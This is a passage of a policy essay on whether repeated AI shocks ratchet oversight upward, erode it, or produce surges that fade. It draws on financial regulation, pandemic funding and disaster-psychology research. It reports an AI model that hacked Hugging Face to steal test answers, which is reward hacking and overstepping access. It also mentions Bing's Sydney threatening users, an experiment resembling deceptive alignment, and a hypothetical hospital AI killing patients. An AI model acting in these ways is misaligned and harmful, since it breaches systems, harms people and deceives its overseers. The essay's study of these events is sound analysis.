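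The Elixir story itself includes several disasters that did not lead to new law. In 1937 the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed out that the drug dinitrophenol had been killing and blinding people for years, and that another, cinchophen, was causing fatal liver damage. Neither had led Congress to pass the bill. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments agreed only a non-binding plan in response. Oversight can also grow without a disaster. Congress tightened the law on pesticide residues, food additives and colourings between 1954 and 1960, after a series of hearings.

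Statistical studies give the ratchet only partial support. Henry and Olekalns (2010), in *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis*, could match only two of four breaks in British spending to major upheavals, while *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* found "some evidence" of ratchets across 69 countries. In the Independent Institute piece, Higgs replies that the ratchet was never meant to fit every case and, correctly, that new powers and changed beliefs don't show up in spending figures. But a theory that allows exceptions, and whose successes can be hard to measure, is difficult to disprove unless someone writes down beforehand what would count as failure.

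If the view is right about AI, each calm period will have more law, staff, money and enforcement than the one before it. New AI laws in American states would support the view if officials still enforced them after news coverage had stopped. A return to the old level would count against it, as when NASA hired safety staff after Challenger and later cut them. A loss of public interest wouldn't count either way, because rules can increase even when people have stopped paying attention.

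Oversight could also rise after every shock, as the ratchet view predicts, and still leave society less well prepared because AI capability grew faster. As an invented example, suppose oversight starts at 10 units and each shock adds six, of which four are lost before the next shock. After five such cycles, oversight has doubled to 20 units. If AI capability doubles in each cycle, it has grown 32-fold.

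## The view that oversight surges and then recedes

Oversight may also rise sharply after a shock and then fall back to roughly where it began. Unlike those who fear eroding vigilance, people who expect this pattern don't think the public is becoming harder to alarm. Each surge may be as strong as the last, but very little of it remains when the next shock arrives. If a ratchet adds six units of oversight per shock and loses four, this process adds six and loses nearly all of them.

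### How an issue goes out of fashion

The economist Anthony Downs described the pattern in a 1972 article on environmental politics, "Up and Down with Ecology". He thought that major domestic problems in the United States tend to pass through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". In the first stage, the problem worries specialists, but hardly anyone else notices it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that a determined effort will fix the problem. In the third stage, they learn how expensive a solution would be and what those who benefit from the current situation would have to give up. Interest then declines because some people are discouraged, others are bored, and a newer problem is usually alarming the public. In the last stage, the issue gets little attention, with occasional revivals of interest.

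Downs thought that agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive it, so his article supports this view less firmly than its title suggests. It is also easy to announce the cycle's last stage too early. In March 2010, a blog post called *Welcome to the 5th & final stage of AGW hysteria* used the cycle to write off global warming, but the issue has remained in politics since.

### Who keeps working after the public stops

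In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, the law professor John Coffee (2012) argues that the financial industry weakens oversight once public anger over a crisis fades. He starts from the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups with a lot at stake organise far more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Banks are therefore better organised than investors, and in ordinary times they get their way. During a crisis, an ambitious politician finds it worthwhile to organise everybody else, and a law passes. After the anger subsides, the banks keep lobbying. Agencies hesitate over the detailed rules, enforcement is weak, and eventually the legislature trims the law itself. Coffee calls this rise and fall the regulatory sine curve.

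On this view, the technical details of a rule are easier to weaken because the public has no opinion about them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's response to the 2008 financial crisis, put banks above a certain size under closer supervision. Coffee (2018) points out in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* that nobody outside the industry has strong feelings about where that threshold should be. The banks did, and Congress later raised it from $50 billion to $250 billion. By contrast, he thinks nobody could have sought the repeal of mutual fund regulation after Bernie Madoff's fraud, because that scandal had a villain everyone could recognise. By the same reasoning, an AI rule about chatbots and children should outlast a reporting duty triggered by a set number of computing operations.

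Coffee accepts that part of the retreat corrects mistakes in laws written in a hurry, and he thinks the $50 billion threshold was probably too low (and $250 billion may be too high). He also notes that the European Union acted more slowly than the United States after 2008 but had retreated far less by 2018. His tentative explanation is that no single party or election controls the EU, so lobbyists have no central target.

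### Ten financial booms and busts

In *Regulatory Cycles*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Dagher (2018) looked for this pattern in ten famous financial crises, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the crashes of the late 2000s. The New Republic lists the countries as Japan, South Korea, England, Ireland, Spain, Sweden and the United States. Dagher used existing historical research to judge whether the government in each case loosened or tightened its laws, enforcement and supervision. He found that governments usually loosened them during the boom and often subsidised credit too. After the crash, voters almost always replaced the government, and its successor overhauled the rules and set up new agencies. The new rules did not always last through the next boom.

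The oldest cases are English. In June 1720 the South Sea Company, whose share price was soaring, got Parliament to pass the Bubble Act, which restricted the formation of rival companies. The Act did not prevent a crash, and Parliament kept it for about a century, which Dagher attributes to the hostility towards finance that the crash left behind. Parliament repealed the Act in June 1825, near the height of another boom, when many of its members had invested in the new companies. By the end of 1826 close to 10% of English banks had failed.

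A law that lasts 105 years is an odd example of oversight that fades, but it does suggest that the retreat depends less on the time passed than on how much money people could make from repeal. That is discouraging for AI, where the shocks since 2022 have come during an investment boom. Later events in England are more encouraging. Banking panics in 1836, 1847 and 1857 each led to further adjustments of the law, and the system became more stable in the long run.

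Dagher chose his cases because they ended in spectacular crashes, so they can't show how often governments loosen the rules without a crash following. Sweden's crisis of the 1990s fits the cycle least well, and he wonders whether stronger institutions explain this. In *Regulatory Cycles*, a later paper with the same main title, Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022) offer a mathematical model in which elections cause the cycle. In the model, competent politicians take risks with regulation to send voters a signal, even though the resulting policy is inefficient.

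### Panic and neglect in pandemic funding

Public health specialists often describe pandemic funding as a cycle of panic and neglect. The bird flu virus H5N1 gave the United States one such cycle. It killed six people in Asia in 1997 and later spread to Europe and Africa, and experts feared that it would start to pass easily between humans. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007) gives the sums that Congress set aside for pandemic flu at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS):

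| Fiscal year | Pandemic flu money for HHS |
|---|---|
| 2004 | $50 million |
| 2005 | $182 million |
| 2006 | $5,683 million |
| 2007 | $100 million |

Funding jumped after the virus reached Europe and Hurricane Katrina raised doubts about the country's readiness for any disaster. The administration asked for three years of emergency money at once. Congress funded the first two years in separate bills and had not funded the third by November 2007. The fall was less steep than it looks in the table, because $2.3 billion of the 2006 total was money that the administration had wanted for 2007. Much of the spending was also meant for vaccine factories and stockpiles, which remain after the funding ends.

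In 2009 a different flu virus, H1N1, caused a pandemic. Congress approved $7.65 billion that June, more than three times what the House and Senate had earlier proposed, according to CIDRAP News' *Congress approves $7.65 billion for pandemic flu response* (2009). The Congressional Research Service's *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* explains that most of it, $5.8 billion, was available only if the president documented a need for it. This second surge was larger than the first, so Congress had evidently not grown numb to flu, although an actual pandemic is a bigger shock than a feared one.

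The standing programmes did worse. The federal government runs one grant programme to prepare hospitals for emergencies and another for state and local health departments. The hospital programme received $515 million in 2003 and $275.5 million in 2020, according to *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19*, which describes one-time infusions of money after disasters followed by a steady loss of what they had achieved. The health department programme at one point stood 40% below its 2006 peak, and *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* adds that local health departments had lost more than 51,000 jobs since 2008. (The recession must account for some of those.)

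After the Ebola outbreak of 2014, the US government designated 56 hospitals as treatment centres. Herstein, Le and colleagues (2020) surveyed them in *Update on Ebola Treatment Center Costs and Sustainability, United States, 2019* and found that each had incurred costs of about $1.76 million. The hospitals relied heavily on federal money, and it was unclear how long they could keep their capabilities if that money ran out in 2020. The White House also created a global health security unit in 2015 but largely disbanded it in 2018 (*The Covid-19 pandemic in the United States*), less than two years before Covid-19 arrived.

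Even Covid-19 doesn't seem to have raised funding for the two grant programmes for long. Together they awarded more than $916 million in fiscal year 2013, according to HHS's *FY2013 PHEP Funding*, and almost $900 million in 2024, according to Congress's auditor, the GAO. Adjusted for inflation, that small fall becomes a large one. The health department programme then received $735 million in both 2025 and 2026, less than the $1 billion that the advocacy group Trust for America's Health was requesting in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026).

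Some capacity does remain, however. Nearly all American health departments can now mobilise staff and distribute medicines in an emergency, which they could not do before the attacks of September 2001. Congress has also resisted some cuts. For 2026 the administration proposed $4.3 billion for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Congress enacted $9.1 billion, close to the previous level, according to the public health schools' association ASPPH. Emergency money disappears within a year or two, while standing programmes shrink slowly and seem to level off well above zero. Someone who believes that oversight ratchets upward could reasonably count this as limited support.

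### Why politicians let preparedness lapse

Elected officials may neglect preparedness because voters don't reward it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with data on federal spending, disaster damage and votes in American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. In simplified form, they estimated this equation for each county and election:

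incumbent party's vote share = county effect + year effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share

The county and year effects control for permanent differences between counties and for the national mood each year. The regression therefore tests whether the president's party did better than usual in counties where spending was higher than usual. Spending is measured as the logarithm of dollars per person, so at higher amounts each doubling counts about the same.

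Voters rewarded relief spending. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in the county. Healy and Malhotra separately estimated, from a 1% rise in relief spending nationwide, that each extra vote cost about $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage over the next election cycle and about $15 in total. The $15 estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from about $3 to $27, but even the low end is a good return. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

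Voters responded to relief from two or three years before an election about as much as to recent relief, so simple impatience does not explain the result very well. They rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, and ignored money for shared purposes such as clearing debris. This is bad news for AI oversight, since an inspectorate pays almost nothing directly to individuals.

Healy and Malhotra also describe how quickly concern can fade where a disaster has just struck. In late 2006, a year after Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection the top concern. The two polls worded the question differently, so the real decline was probably smaller. Flood protection had also fallen behind after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government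 began improving the city's levees and planned to finish in 1978, but it later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still incomplete when Katrina struck in 2005.

Voters may care more about preparedness than their reputation suggests. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Both findings could be true, because people can favour preparedness when asked about it and still not vote on it. But if legislators neglect preparedness because they misjudge what voters want, the neglect should be easier to correct.

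### Lulls in AI progress

The policy analyst Anton Leicht applied similar reasoning to AI in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (August 2024). He argues that a plateau in AI progress would make policymakers complacent just as industry pressed them to remove safeguards. They might also decide that earlier warnings had been false alarms and distrust the next one from the same people. Meanwhile, computing power would keep getting cheaper and more businesses would come to depend on AI, so progress could be explosive once it resumed. This scenario depends on a lull, and there has not been much of one since he wrote.

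Simulations give a little more evidence. In the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies racing to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of three facilitators who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Government policy in the games tended to be slow and reactive, and American elections disrupted long-term strategy. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it a low priority internally, which is consistent with Coffee's account. The games fit the claim that oversight recedes better than the claim that it surges, because policy was slow. They also reflect players' beliefs about governments, which may be wrong.

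Closely spaced AI shocks could hide the pattern for some time. If, for illustration, the oversight added by a shock halves every year, 22% of it is left after 26 months, the gap between shocks that followed ChatGPT's release, but 89% is left after two months. As long as shocks kept coming at short intervals, fading oversight would look like a ratchet, and people would discover the difference only during a long quiet period.

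## The view that nobody should wait for shocks

People who expect vigilance to erode, oversight to ratchet upward or each surge to fade all treat shocks as the trigger for policy change. Some writers think it is unwise to depend on shocks. They argue that a useful shock may never come, or that people may draw the wrong lesson from it, so anyone who wants safer AI should make the case now with existing evidence.

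### How a wake-up call can fail

Anton Leicht, who warned in 2024 about lulls in AI progress, has also criticised a common habit among people who work on AI policy. They propose something no legislature would currently pass, and when told so, they reply that an alarming event will soon make it possible. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht compares them to the French defence planners of the 1930s. Germany's behaviour alarmed the planners, who sped up work on the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications suited to stopping the infantry of the previous war, but the German army drove around it in 1940.

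Leicht doubts that near misses have much political force. A company's tests might catch a dangerous model before release, or a laboratory supplier might grow suspicious of an AI agent's order for a pathogen. Such events look alarming in a presentation but seldom make national headlines. If AI harms become more likely over time without first appearing in smaller versions, the public may notice nothing until one succeeds. Good safeguards could make this worse if they stop amateurs but not a well-funded group, because there would be no small attacks to learn from and the first visible one could be very large.

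Even after serious harm, investigators may discover AI's role too late. When attackers bring down a power grid, the explanation of how they did it comes much later, if at all. An attack by an amateur with a capable AI model looks a lot like one by a skilled human team. By the time investigators can tell which it was, legislators may have tightened the security rules for power companies and left AI models alone. Leicht makes the same point about pandemics, noting that serious discussion of a possible laboratory origin for Covid-19 began years after the virus had killed millions.

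A shock can also draw attention to the wrong issue. AI companies have the strongest reasons to prevent the worst harms, so the harms they fail to prevent may be fairly minor, such as a deepfake (a realistic fabricated video) that panics the stock market. Legislators would respond by regulating online platforms. After a wave of layoffs, they would turn to unions and employers, many of whom distrust the people now working on AI policy.

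Leicht's last argument matters most for repeated shocks. He suspects that the largest political effect comes the first time a politician gathers staff to ask what they think about AI. After that, the parties have taken positions and drafted bills, so a later, more relevant shock changes less. If he is right, the order in which shocks arrive matters more than how many there are.

The events of 2026 only partly fit these arguments. The Hugging Face attack did little damage but made international news, including in Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Jacob Coxon resigned almost four years after ChatGPT's release, yet Senator Ted Cruz was calling for guardrails within two days. Leicht allows that later shocks will change some minds, so one senator's response doesn't refute him. But if the early shocks had fixed people's positions, the reaction in September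 2026 should have been weaker.

### Who decides that a shot was a warning

The essayist Gwern raises a more basic objection in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, which is that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People call an event a disaster if it does serious harm, but if it doesn't, one observer can conclude that the danger came frighteningly close and another that it was exaggerated, since nothing bad happened. Someone who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot has therefore promised very little, because they also decide whether one has occurred.

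Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened in 2023 to kill users or report them to the police. It could do neither, and people found the threats funny, sharing jokes and songs about Sydney while Microsoft patched the chatbot. Gwern expects early warning shots in general to be clumsy and perhaps even endearing, like a small child's threats.

In July, OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to its test, as Willison (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. By late August OpenAI was calling the incident a "warning shot" to the world, according to Muncaster (2026) in *OpenAI*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute had attributed the same attack to a faulty reward. Gwern is right that people can agree on the facts of an incident and still disagree about whether it was a warning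 shot. But Gwern's conclusion that there will be no warning shots goes too far. It follows only that nobody can count on everyone else recognising one.

Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most capable AI systems. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) calls it callous to hope for an AI disaster, even though she might seem to have a lot to gain from one. Her work aims to prevent disasters, and she thinks looking for the bright side of failure distracts people from that goal.

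She also doubts that a disaster would help. In her example, an AI system that runs equipment in intensive care units decides that its patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand of them in various ways. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update. Newspapers report on the poor state of hospital technology, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. The next time, people worry less because they have heard similar stories before, which is the habituation that the erosion view predicts.

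An obvious remedy for Gwern's problem is to agree beforehand on what would count. Elmore describes a loose agreement of this kind that failed. She recalls that before ChatGPT, everyone in AI safety said that deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its trainers' goals, would be a reason to stop development at once. When an Anthropic experiment produced something very like it, experts argued over whether it was exactly what they had meant, and the chance to act on the agreement passed. A laboratory result can differ from a feared event in ways that matter, but nobody had written down which differences those were.

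### Eight conditions and the Hugging Face attack

In 2026, some supporters of an immediate halt to frontier AI development (work on the most capable general models) set out eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to bring about an effective response. The Hugging Face attack meets some of them easily and others hardly at all:

| Condition | What it requires | Hugging Face attack, July 2026 |
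|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible enough to expect | Met, since it happened |
| Timely | It comes while prevention is still possible | Probably met |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression on people | Mostly not met |
| Sudden | It happens fast enough for people to share a moment of alarm | Met |
| Unexpected | People see something they had thought implausible | Met for many people |
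| Attributed | People believe that AI caused it | Met |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Mostly not met |
| Response available | Advocates have a workable policy ready | Partly met |

The attribution here is surprising, given what Leicht predicted about cyberattacks. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole intrusion, though it didn't yet know which model was involved. Five days later OpenAI said that the agent was its own. The November 2025 espionage campaign also came to light because Anthropic, which ran the model, disclosed it. This is less reassuring than it seems, because when attackers run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, no AI company has records to search.

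The attack also surprised people in the industry. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who found it "quite mind-blowing" that the models had done all this on their own, and an executive at another technology company who called the incident "extremely scary".

Most other people had little reason to feel anything. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited number of internal datasets and several credentials, and that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. Older cyberattacks suggest that public reaction depends more on disruption to daily life than on the attackers' technical skill. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They did not touch the pipeline's controls,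 but the company shut the pipeline down, and motorists queued to panic-buy petrol. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid was more sophisticated, but it cut power to about 230,000 people for only a few hours and made little lasting impression outside the security profession.

As for backlash, the companies involved concluded that defenders need more AI. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that models skilled at cyberattacks could help security teams find weaknesses first. Delangue called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes other AI executives asking OpenAI to explain what had happened, which is a much weaker demand than a halt. Legislators did introduce bills afterwards, so the response was not entirely enthusiastic.

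The backlash condition depends heavily on what its supporters want. They favour a halt, so they count an event that leads to better network security as a failure. Someone who wants governments to inspect AI companies, but is content for development to continue, could count the same event as a success. Part of the pessimism about warning shots therefore comes from judging them against the goal of a halt.

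Requiring a single event to meet every condition also makes success look rarer than it may be over a series of shocks. As an invented example, suppose a shock has an 80% chance of meeting each of the seven conditions besides likelihood, and that these chances are independent across conditions and shocks. One shock then has only a 21% chance of meeting all seven (0.8^7), but there is about a 90% chance that at least one of ten such shocks will. Independence is a generous assumption, because people can argue that defenders need AI too after the next attack just as they could after this one. Still, the halt's supporters accept that effective governance might come through a series of shocks and imperfect policies, with no single decisive event.

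### The outages of November 2026

Four months after the Hugging Face attack, a series of outages disrupted Americans' daily lives, and they had no clear idea whether AI was to blame. On 11 November, Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had trouble on 16 November, as did Apple, Marriott and an internal National Security Agency network the next day. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures.

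Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix and said that "AI / agents" had not caused it. The NSA's outage is harder to classify. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and organisations were rushing to install fixes.

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that after this patching some systems did "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. People could fairly call that either a maintenance failure or an effect of AI. Someone did break into an unclassified CIA system, but it was unclear who.

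In a poll reported in Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, 46% already thought the glitches were no coincidence. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reported panic buying. In *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop*, Greenwood (2026) thought AI was unlikely to have directly caused the grounded flights, and blamed the technology industry for the fact that nobody believed it. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reported that suspected bots produced nearly a third of the conspiratorial posts.

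In Elmore's hospital story, people accept innocent explanations for something AI did, whereas in November many people rejected innocent explanations that the evidence supported. This mistake might not matter under the eight conditions, because attribution requires only that people believe AI was responsible. But a law based on a mistaken belief is easy to attack once investigators publish their findings, and it may regulate the wrong thing. Leicht's remedy looks better. It would fund the ability to establish AI's role quickly, while the policy window is still open.

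### What preparation can add

Elmore and Leicht don't deny that shocks can change policy, but they reject waiting for one as a plan. Elmore thinks a warning shot works on people who already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. ChatGPT was a warning shot for her. She had thought for years about whether machines could master language, and when she saw one hold a conversation, she left her job in another field and founded PauseAI US within months. Millions of less prepared people saw the same chatbot and didn't respond that way.

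Stefan Torges, replying to Elmore's essay online, pointed to political science research on how policy barely changes for long periods and then changes a lot at once. He thought ChatGPT fitted this pattern because it prompted a flurry of policymaking, though little of it lasted. He agreed that using such moments takes groundwork, but was unsure what kind.

Elmore would teach the public a general way of thinking about AI danger, because nobody can predict which event will occur. Leicht would build alliances with unions and AI ethicists, so that today's policy specialists aren't excluded from the policy discussion after a shock about jobs or deepfakes. The two plans are compatible, but an organisation with a small budget might have to choose between them.

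Past disasters offer some guidance on what to prepare, at least for international agreements. Five conditions seem to help:

- an existing institution with technical expertise and the standing to bring governments together
- a clear cause
- harm that crosses borders
- governments whose interests are reasonably well aligned
- a solution that is ready to use

Chernobyl met all five fairly well. The Soviet Union at first concealed the explosion, but two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, and nobody could seriously dispute where it came from. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already employed nuclear experts and people who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Neither side in the Cold War had to attend a conference called by the other. Governments agreed the two treaties in five months, one on giving early notice of nuclear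 accidents and the other on assistance after them. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, though a far more complicated treaty, took nine years to negotiate.

It is harder to explain why Fukushima led only to a non-binding plan, since the IAEA still existed and the cause was clear. Other governments may have felt less pressure because the worst contamination stayed inside Japan. Alternatively, the conventions agreed after Chernobyl may have already closed the most obvious gaps. If the second explanation is right, Fukushima is poor evidence that shocks fail, because an earlier shock had already prompted some of the needed reforms.

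The five conditions can't settle which explanation is right. They come from a comparison of a few prominent cases, mainly Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and Covid-19, chosen partly because people in AI governance often cite them. With five conditions and so few cases, almost any outcome can be explained. It is also easy to read aligned interests into a case after governments have signed an agreement. National laws may also require less than international agreements do. The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths of 1937 happened within one country, and Congress acted the next year.

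The case for building institutions early is still strong, because an institution takes longer to create than a policy window usually lasts. The 1987 ozone treaty drew on years of earlier work, and the IAEA was founded in 1957, almost three decades before it had to deal with Chernobyl.

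## Do repeated shocks dull people or sharpen them?

Research on natural hazards offers a way to test whether repeated shocks erode vigilance. AI has produced only a few years of shocks, but hurricanes, tornadoes and floods return to the same places, and researchers have recorded how residents respond. Residents who have come through several of these events unharmed may react less to the next one (habituation), or they may react more strongly each time (sensitisation).

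Some researchers ask people how they feel about a hazard, some ask how dangerous they think it is, and some check whether they bought insurance or left town. These measures don't always match. A homeowner can worry about floods and never insure the house, while a calm neighbour may buy a policy because the bank requires it.

### Near misses in the laboratory

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to judge a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version they read. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and quite differently after a failure. Only chance separated the near miss from the failure, so the ratings partly reflected luck. The normalization of deviance at NASA depended on the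 same kind of judgement.

In a second set of experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from mental associations and the estimate from applying rules. If so, these people weren't making the statistical inference that an observer of ten harmless incidents might make, and showing them a more accurate estimate of the risk might not change how they felt.

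Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, had about 100 business students and people interested in risk imagine that they had just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area and had to decide about flood insurance. According to ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), one group learned nothing about past near misses, another learned of one the year before, and a third of near misses in each of the past three seasons. People who knew of a near miss chose less insurance, and some chose none. In a second experiment, those who knew of one were also less willing to evacuate as a hurricane approached. Newswise reports that experts in risk analysis and natural disasters made the same mistake as everyone else.

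A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. This held for decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and for people with varying expertise.

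Dillon calls the first kind a resilient near miss, because people take their escape as a sign that they or their defences can cope, and the second a vulnerable near miss. She explains in *Close encounters* that visible harm pushes people towards the second interpretation. People whose house survives a hurricane that flattens the one next door are more likely to feel vulnerable than people who were spared because the hurricane died out at sea.

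Dillon and Tinsley (2015) looked for the reason in two later experiments. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, they found that people who knew of a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who knew of no near miss, or of one with conspicuous bad effects. All the groups had the same appetite for risk, but the harmless near miss had made people more optimistic, which helped to explain why they did less.

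All these people were making hypothetical choices, and someone who ticks "stay" in a classroom might still drive inland when a police officer knocks. But *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research that found a similar result after a real disaster, the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in northern California. Residents who had come through it without much damage tended to assume that later threats would also be limited, so they discounted the warnings about aftershocks.

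These experiments are fair evidence that surviving an event by luck can make people less cautious. They are weaker evidence that each further escape makes people even less cautious, because most compared people who knew of a near miss with people who didn't, and did not follow anyone through a long series of near misses.

### Tornado warnings that come to nothing

Tornado warnings provide a longer series. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado appears where and when forecasters said it would. This makes them a good way to test whether people stop heeding warnings after repeated false alarms.

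Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used American records of deaths and injuries from 1986 onwards to compare areas by their false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, after allowing for how often tornadoes struck, how strong they were and how much warning people had. Casualty records don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but they can't establish that people died because they had stopped believing the warnings, since they don't show what the victims were thinking.

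Later work has found a weaker effect or none. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states in summer 2016 and matched their answers to local warning records. On average, 87 to 88% of the warnings in a respondent's county had been false alarms. Respondents put the figure at 39%, and their estimates were unrelated to the actual rate in their county. They had apparently not noticed many of the false alarms, which would make it hard to grow tired of them.

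Neither the true false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people said they had taken shelter or gathered supplies. People who believed that false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report having acted, with about 8% higher odds for each extra ten percentage points in the perceived ratio. Acting could have raised the perceived ratio, since people who took shelter from a tornado that never came have good reason to remember it.

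Lim and colleagues also asked how people felt after a false alarm. They reported much more relief and gratitude than during the warning itself, and no more anger. Asked what they would do next time, 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess the next warning. (Some people evidently agreed with both.)

This result is limited because people may exaggerate how sensibly they behave, and because about 30% of the respondents lived in counties where every recorded warning had been a false alarm. The actual false-alarm ratio therefore varied fairly little, which makes an effect harder to detect. An earlier survey of 804 Americans, by Trainor and colleagues, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action.

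Evidence on evacuation is divided too. In 1996 many South Carolinians left home for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the earlier false alarm played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to leave. But *Behavioral Fatigue*, a review prompted by the Covid-19 pandemic, cites many reports that people stop complying after several false alarms about wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides. The review suggests that some of this may be real fatigue, because evacuating is exhausting even when it goes well, and people may dread doing it again even if they trust the forecast.

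False alarms could damage trust in warnings about AI more than trust in tornado warnings. People in Alabama know that tornadoes exist, so a false alarm makes them doubt the forecast rather than the hazard. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so a person who hears several warnings of one and sees none happen may conclude that the danger never existed.

### How long people act on a flood

Insurance records show directly what people did, and they cover people who had actually been flooded. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, combined 18 years of American flood insurance data with records of 643 floods serious enough for a presidential disaster declaration. Together, these floods hit 92% of the counties he studied. The government does not raise a household's premium because its home has flooded, so price probably does not explain a jump in purchases after a flood.

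The number of insured homeowners in a flooded community rose by as much as 9%, then fell steadily. After nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect. When the community flooded again, the number rose and fell in the same way.

A similar response each time counts against both habituation and sensitisation. The pattern looks much more like the surge and retreat that some people expect of government oversight, except that here households retreat one by one. People would respond again to the next flood, even though an observer who checked only in the eighth year might conclude that they had grown numb.

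Part of the decline may come from people moving. Insurance take-up fell faster in communities with growing populations, where more of the residents had arrived since the flood. Gallagher had only community totals, so he couldn't distinguish residents who forgot the flood from residents who left.

People also bought insurance after floods they had only watched on television. In places that stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded community, the increase was about a third as large as in the flooded community and lasted six years. It was the same size whether or not the two places had similar flood histories, so viewers weren't considering how relevant the news was to them. Most people also experience AI shocks second-hand.

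A flood can have a longer effect on people it surprises. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, found that insurance increased after one large episode of flooding. The increase vanished after three years in the official flood zone but persisted just outside it, where buying insurance is entirely voluntary. One explanation is that the flood only reminded residents of the zone of a risk they already knew about, and the reminder wore off, while people outside the zone learned that they were at risk too, which was harder to forget.

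Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, examined 1,293 settlements founded in the Czech lands over nine centuries, a period that included seven extreme floods. They measured each settlement's height above the nearest watercourse. In the 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements on higher ground than before. In the following 25 years, they founded them at roughly the old level again. Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood depended on living witnesses.

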